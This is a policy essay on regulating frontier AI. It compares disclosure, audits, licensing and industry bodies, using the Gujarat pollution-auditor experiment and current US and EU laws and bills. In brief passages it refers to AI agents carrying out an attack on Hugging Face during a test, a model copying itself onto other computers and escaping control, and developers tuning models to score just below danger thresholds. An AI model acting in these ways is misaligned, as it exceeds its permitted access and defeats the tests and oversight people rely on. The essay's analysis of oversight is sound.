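Frontier AI could cause much greater harm than forensic testing. After Randox, other laboratories could retest samples and courts could overturn convictions, though too late to spare people the consequences. Nobody could reverse a pandemic that an AI model had helped someone start. Known AI incidents have been far less serious, and people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but the possibility makes it much more dangerous to wait and see whether self-regulation works.

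The companies' size has mixed effects. Crime scene units struggled with the work of accreditation, while a company that hopes to raise $30 billion can afford any audit it needs. But a fine like the £2.31 million one that 23andMe received in Britain would do little to deter OpenAI. A government may also hesitate to stop a company it depends on, a problem British courts already have with Eurofins.

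International rivalry has no real equivalent in genetics or forensics. A British laboratory that spent six months validating a method did not have to worry that a Chinese laboratory would take over its police work, and no government told GEDmatch that the country's future depended on beating foreign competitors. These cases therefore can't show how well a code would survive when governments want its members to move faster.

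## When is a statute, an audit or a licence the right remedy?

Self-regulation can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. A duty to report break-ins helps when companies hide them, but it won't stop a company that openly takes a dangerous risk because its rivals do. The table matches each common failure with the tool that most directly corrects it.

| Failure | Tool | Main cost | How the tool usually fails |
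|---|---|---|---|
| Companies hide what they do | A legal duty to disclose it | Staff time, and details that may help rivals or thieves | Reports are vague, or nobody acts on them |
| Outsiders can't check a company's claims | An independent audit | Fees, and access to confidential systems | The auditor goes easy on the client, or applies a weak standard |
| Companies free-ride on others' good conduct | A statute, or compulsory membership of a body that can punish | A bad rule binds everyone | Industry shapes the rules, or they go out of date |
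| Nobody could undo the harm | A licence | Delay, even for safe products | The authority approves nearly everything, or keeps newcomers out |

Disclosure takes the least work of these tools because a company already has most of the information. It works only if somebody who reads the reports can respond to them, and the main users of the US Toxics Release Inventory turned out to be regulators. A company also can't disclose what it doesn't know, so a reporting deadline would not have shortened the week OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

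A statute is worth its rigidity when careful companies lose business to careless ones. The legislature can write the technical rules itself or require companies to join a body that writes them, as American brokers must join FINRA. Either way, the duty is hard to enforce against a foreign developer that releases its model for anyone to download.

Licensing suits irreversible harm because the company needs approval before it acts. If the licensing authority is slow or unsure, the product stays off the market. When officials instead have the power to stop a product, the burden is on them to act, and the product stays on sale while they are slow or unsure.

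Because a licence requires review before release, it is safer against catastrophes but more burdensome for everything else. Suppose an agency has four teams, and each needs three months to review an AI model, so the agency can review 16 models a year. If developers submit 24 a year, eight are still waiting at the end of the first year and 16 at the end of the second, even though most may be harmless. Officials will then be tempted to shorten the reviews, and the licence may become a formality.

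### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution for the state's pollution control board, which could order a plant to close.

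Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the board for two years and studied 473 plants. A lottery put 233 of the plants into a reformed system, while the rest kept choosing and paying their auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't look for a lenient one.
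- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a thorough audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back to a random sample of plants and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, many of the reports were false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from chimneys, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings were also bunched just below the legal limit, which careless measurement would not explain.

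Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups also reported more truthfully under the reform, so the improvement came from the new incentives and not simply from better auditors.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the reformed group relative to the other group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest action from the board if an auditor reported their pollution accurately.

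The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed, but simple arithmetic suggests that the changes reinforce one another. Suppose an auditor would lose a client worth £1 million by reporting honestly, and £10 million in future work if caught lying. Lying is then profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 10%. If somebody else assigns the clients, the auditor loses nothing by being honest, and lying loses money on average even if the chance of discovery is only 1%.

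Gujarat also had numerical pollution limits and a regulator that could punish plants. Responsible Care had neither, and its auditors made no measurable difference to emissions. Honest auditors probably reduce harm only if they have a clear standard to apply and someone acts on what they find.

### Who would choose and pay an AI company's auditor?

Under the White House Accord, AI companies hire their own auditors. The main bill on frontier AI in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would mostly keep this arrangement but add several safeguards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

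The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside check. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and has revenue above $50 million would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. One that has spent at least $10 billion and has revenue above $5 billion would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework was good enough. About five companies meet the higher thresholds, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

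| | Gujarat's reform | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | A lottery | The company | The company | The company, from those with a licence |
| Who pays | A central pool | The company, presumably | The company, but the result can't affect the fee | The company, presumably |
| Who receives the report | The regulator | A committee of the company's board | The company, which then publishes a redacted version | A federal official and the company, at the same time |
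| Who can recheck the work | Independent engineers | No one in particular | No one in particular | The official can order another assessment |

The ban on fees that depend on the result would probably not be enough. A plant in Gujarat could pressure its auditor without putting anything in the contract, because it could hire someone else the next year. An AI company could do the same, and the threat would be more serious in a market with about five very large clients. A verifier that worked for all five might lose a fifth of its income if one left, and a verifier with only one client might lose all of it.

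The bill gives a licensed verifier stronger reasons to be honest than an ordinary auditor has. Its licence depends on independence from the AI industry. Officials must also revoke the licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. But nobody could sue it over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so its incentive to be honest would depend almost entirely on how strictly officials used their power over licences.

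Random assignment would be harder for AI than for chimneys. There are few qualified evaluators, and a lottery might assign a company an evaluator whose main client had been a rival. The government could instead choose from evaluators without a conflict of interest, rotate them every few years and pay them from a levy on developers. A second team could also repeat tests on a saved copy of a model, but it would be much harder to recheck what managers did with a warning six months earlier.

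*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia said his colleagues were also discussing how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors. Fiefia's concern is valid, and so is the reply from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, that legislators first had to define what an audit would measure.

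### What AI law now requires

Most AI law requires developers to describe their safety practices, but less of it requires anyone to check them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

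New York's RAISE Act has similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. Earlier versions of both laws required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The final versions only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation.

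California later passed two laws on AI verifiers and auditors. The version of SB 813 that Thomas described in April 2026, before the bill passed, set up a commission to license independent verifiers, and companies that chose to use one could get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, required AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. Neither version required developers to have an audit.

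The EU has the strongest powers of any of these governments. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

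| Law | Does it compel disclosure? | Does it compel outside verification? | Does it require permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 813 (April 2026 version) | No general duty | No, but it rewards verification | No |
| California AB 1405 (as introduced) | By auditors | No, but it regulates those who do it | No |
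| EU AI Act | Yes, largely to regulators | Not routinely, but the Commission can evaluate a model | No, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |

ARI complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This seems right about the American laws, which let each developer write its own framework. It is less fair to the EU, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. But in December 2026 the Commission's powers were only a few months old, so nobody could know how firmly it would use them.

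### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI, but it had several competing proposals, including one that Anthropic had drafted and shared with members. The table compares three of them.

| | FRONTIER Act (July version) | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before |
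| When the government can intervene | An imminent risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage | A near-term risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control | After certain catastrophic incidents |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Regular reviews by evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | No auditor in its main provisions |
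| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Effect on state law | Bars new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides some state laws on the same subjects | Its sponsor wants federal rules to be a minimum |

The size thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill come from a framework the company published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes that framework as the basis for the bill.

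The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a fairly strong emergency power to stop a company from developing, selling or internally using a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a provisional order could last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

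Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to suspend a model, and it would need a judge's approval first. That requirement would protect a company from an official with a weak case or a political motive, but the delay matters if a model is already copying itself onto other computers. Anthropic has its own reasons to prefer a court. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models.

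Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a licence. The FRONTIER Act would bar large developers from operating unless they file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee, but it gives no safety grounds for rejecting the statement. The second bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to a ban. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency existed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

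The FRONTIER Act's standard for "acceptable" protection is also permissive. A developer would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would be acceptable at a 4% chance of catastrophe but not at 6%. Few people would willingly accept a 4% chance, and no verifier could reliably tell it from 6%.

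The bill could also become less protective as technology improves. It lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, some of those models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, even though Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill covers only systems available to others and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The revenue rule also seems to leave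 out a new system in its first year, however dangerous, because it earned nothing the year before.

The FRONTIER Act would have handled that attack better, because its duty to report within 72 hours covers any "loss of control" of a frontier model, including a model used internally. But its emergency power might not have applied. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so the Secretary would have had to argue that much worse was about to happen.

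### A federal floor or a ceiling

On 19 November, Trahan proposed a major change to the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. By the start of December she had published a summary of the revision but not its text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

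Technology companies generally want a single national rule. Schruers told Keith's panel that states might define the same product differently, and that small businesses would find this hardest to manage. Fiefia objected to an earlier proposal that would have blocked state rules for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". His point is a good one, because the main risks of AI have changed since legislators wrote the first state bills.

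A federal floor leaves states free to respond, but someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question about the revision. Comparing a state law that covers more companies with a federal law that has higher fines is much harder than comparing a 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one.

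The July bill would also take time to put into effect. Officials would have 180 days to write the first rules, and companies would have a year before their first audits. The largest developers would not need a verifier until at least a year after the first suitable one was licensed. AVERI, an institute that works on AI audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But it asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements were ready, to avoid a gap of a year or more.

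None of the three speakers on Keith's panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### An industry body with a supervisor

Thomas wants Congress to turn the Frontier Model Forum into a self-regulatory organisation with legal powers. Every developer above a certain size would have to join. The Forum would write and enforce rules on catastrophic risks, and a new federal agency would have the final say over the rules and their enforcement. Fees from members would pay for the work.

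In his example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of dangerous biological knowledge would have to run further tests and send the results to the Forum before release. If the results were inadequate, the Forum could require better safeguards or block the model. If the company released it anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and impose a fine, and the agency could go to court if the Forum did nothing.

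This amounts to a licence for dangerous models, but most models would avoid the delay because they would never reach the threshold. Compulsory membership would also deal with free riding. However, the scheme would fail if the test could not identify dangerous models, or if developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, much as auditors in Gujarat once reported pollution just below the legal limit.

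### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefer competition to a single industry body. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that the government set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and less intrusive methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

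This approach is attractive because officials don't need to know the best way to make a model safe. They do need to measure whether it is safe, which is practical for frequent accidents but not for rare disasters. Suppose the clients of a strict regulator have, between them, a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and those of a lax regulator have a 2% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record and the lax one has an 82% chance. The government could hardly tell them apart from their records, and companies would have good reason to choose the cheaper one.

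The government could judge the regulators by safety tests instead of disasters. Thomas objects that it would then have to develop and run its own tests to check the regulators' results, which would duplicate much of their work. Some duplication may be worthwhile, since Gujarat's auditors began reporting more honestly partly because someone repeated their measurements.

Another version of the idea relies on peer pressure. Companies could join a government-approved private body in return for protection from lawsuits. If one member's carelessness led the government to withdraw its approval, all the members would lose their protection. Thomas points out that this pressure is weak in a body with very few members. The pressure could also encourage members to hide one another's mistakes, as genetic genealogists did with the GEDmatch loophole.

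The FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers is a cautious form of regulatory market. Several private firms could compete for clients, but the government would set minimum requirements, receive every report and keep the power to stop a model.

### Capture, delay, expertise and newcomers

Industry capture is the most serious worry about Thomas's plan, because every member would have a seat on the Forum's board. He replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that public consultation, independent directors and a supervising agency would at least bring some of this into the open. His plan could therefore be better than the present arrangement, but it may still not be good enough. The agency could require a majority of independent directors, as the SEC does for FINRA. The FRONTIER Act would also have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers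 were independent of the industry.

Laws are also slow to change, and Thomas notes that a rulebook written for one generation of models may need substantial revision for the next. He proposes copying FINRA's fast track for minor rule changes so that the Forum could update the details of a test immediately. Some duties, such as reporting a break-in within 72 hours or giving an auditor access to records, hardly need updating, and a legislature can safely put those in a statute.

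Expertise is harder to legislate for. ARI says that an independent private market for AI assurance doesn't yet exist, so the government should do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to private firms it has approved. But the government may not have the staff either. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this complaint, and the bill's text supports it. The bill gives one new official the job of writing rules, licensing verifiers and reviewing incidents, but developers' fees would cover only the cost of the register.

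The best reply is that the work is specialised but there isn't much of it. Only about five companies would need a full-time verifier, and verifiers could hire specialists for part of an assessment. Thomas's industry body could pay market salaries from members' fees and borrow safety researchers from the companies. Those researchers would understand the models but expect to return to their employers, so they should help write the tests and others should judge the results. England's forensic regulator received legal powers but only a handful of staff, which suggests that Congress should settle the budget early.

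Regulation may also protect established companies from new competitors. The usual response is to exempt small firms, which the FRONTIER Act partly does. A company with little revenue that trained a frontier model would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents, but would not need an audit. One national standard might also help newcomers, since large companies can more easily afford lawyers in 50 states. A licence would be much harder on newcomers, because a new company might run out of money while waiting for permission to sell its first product.
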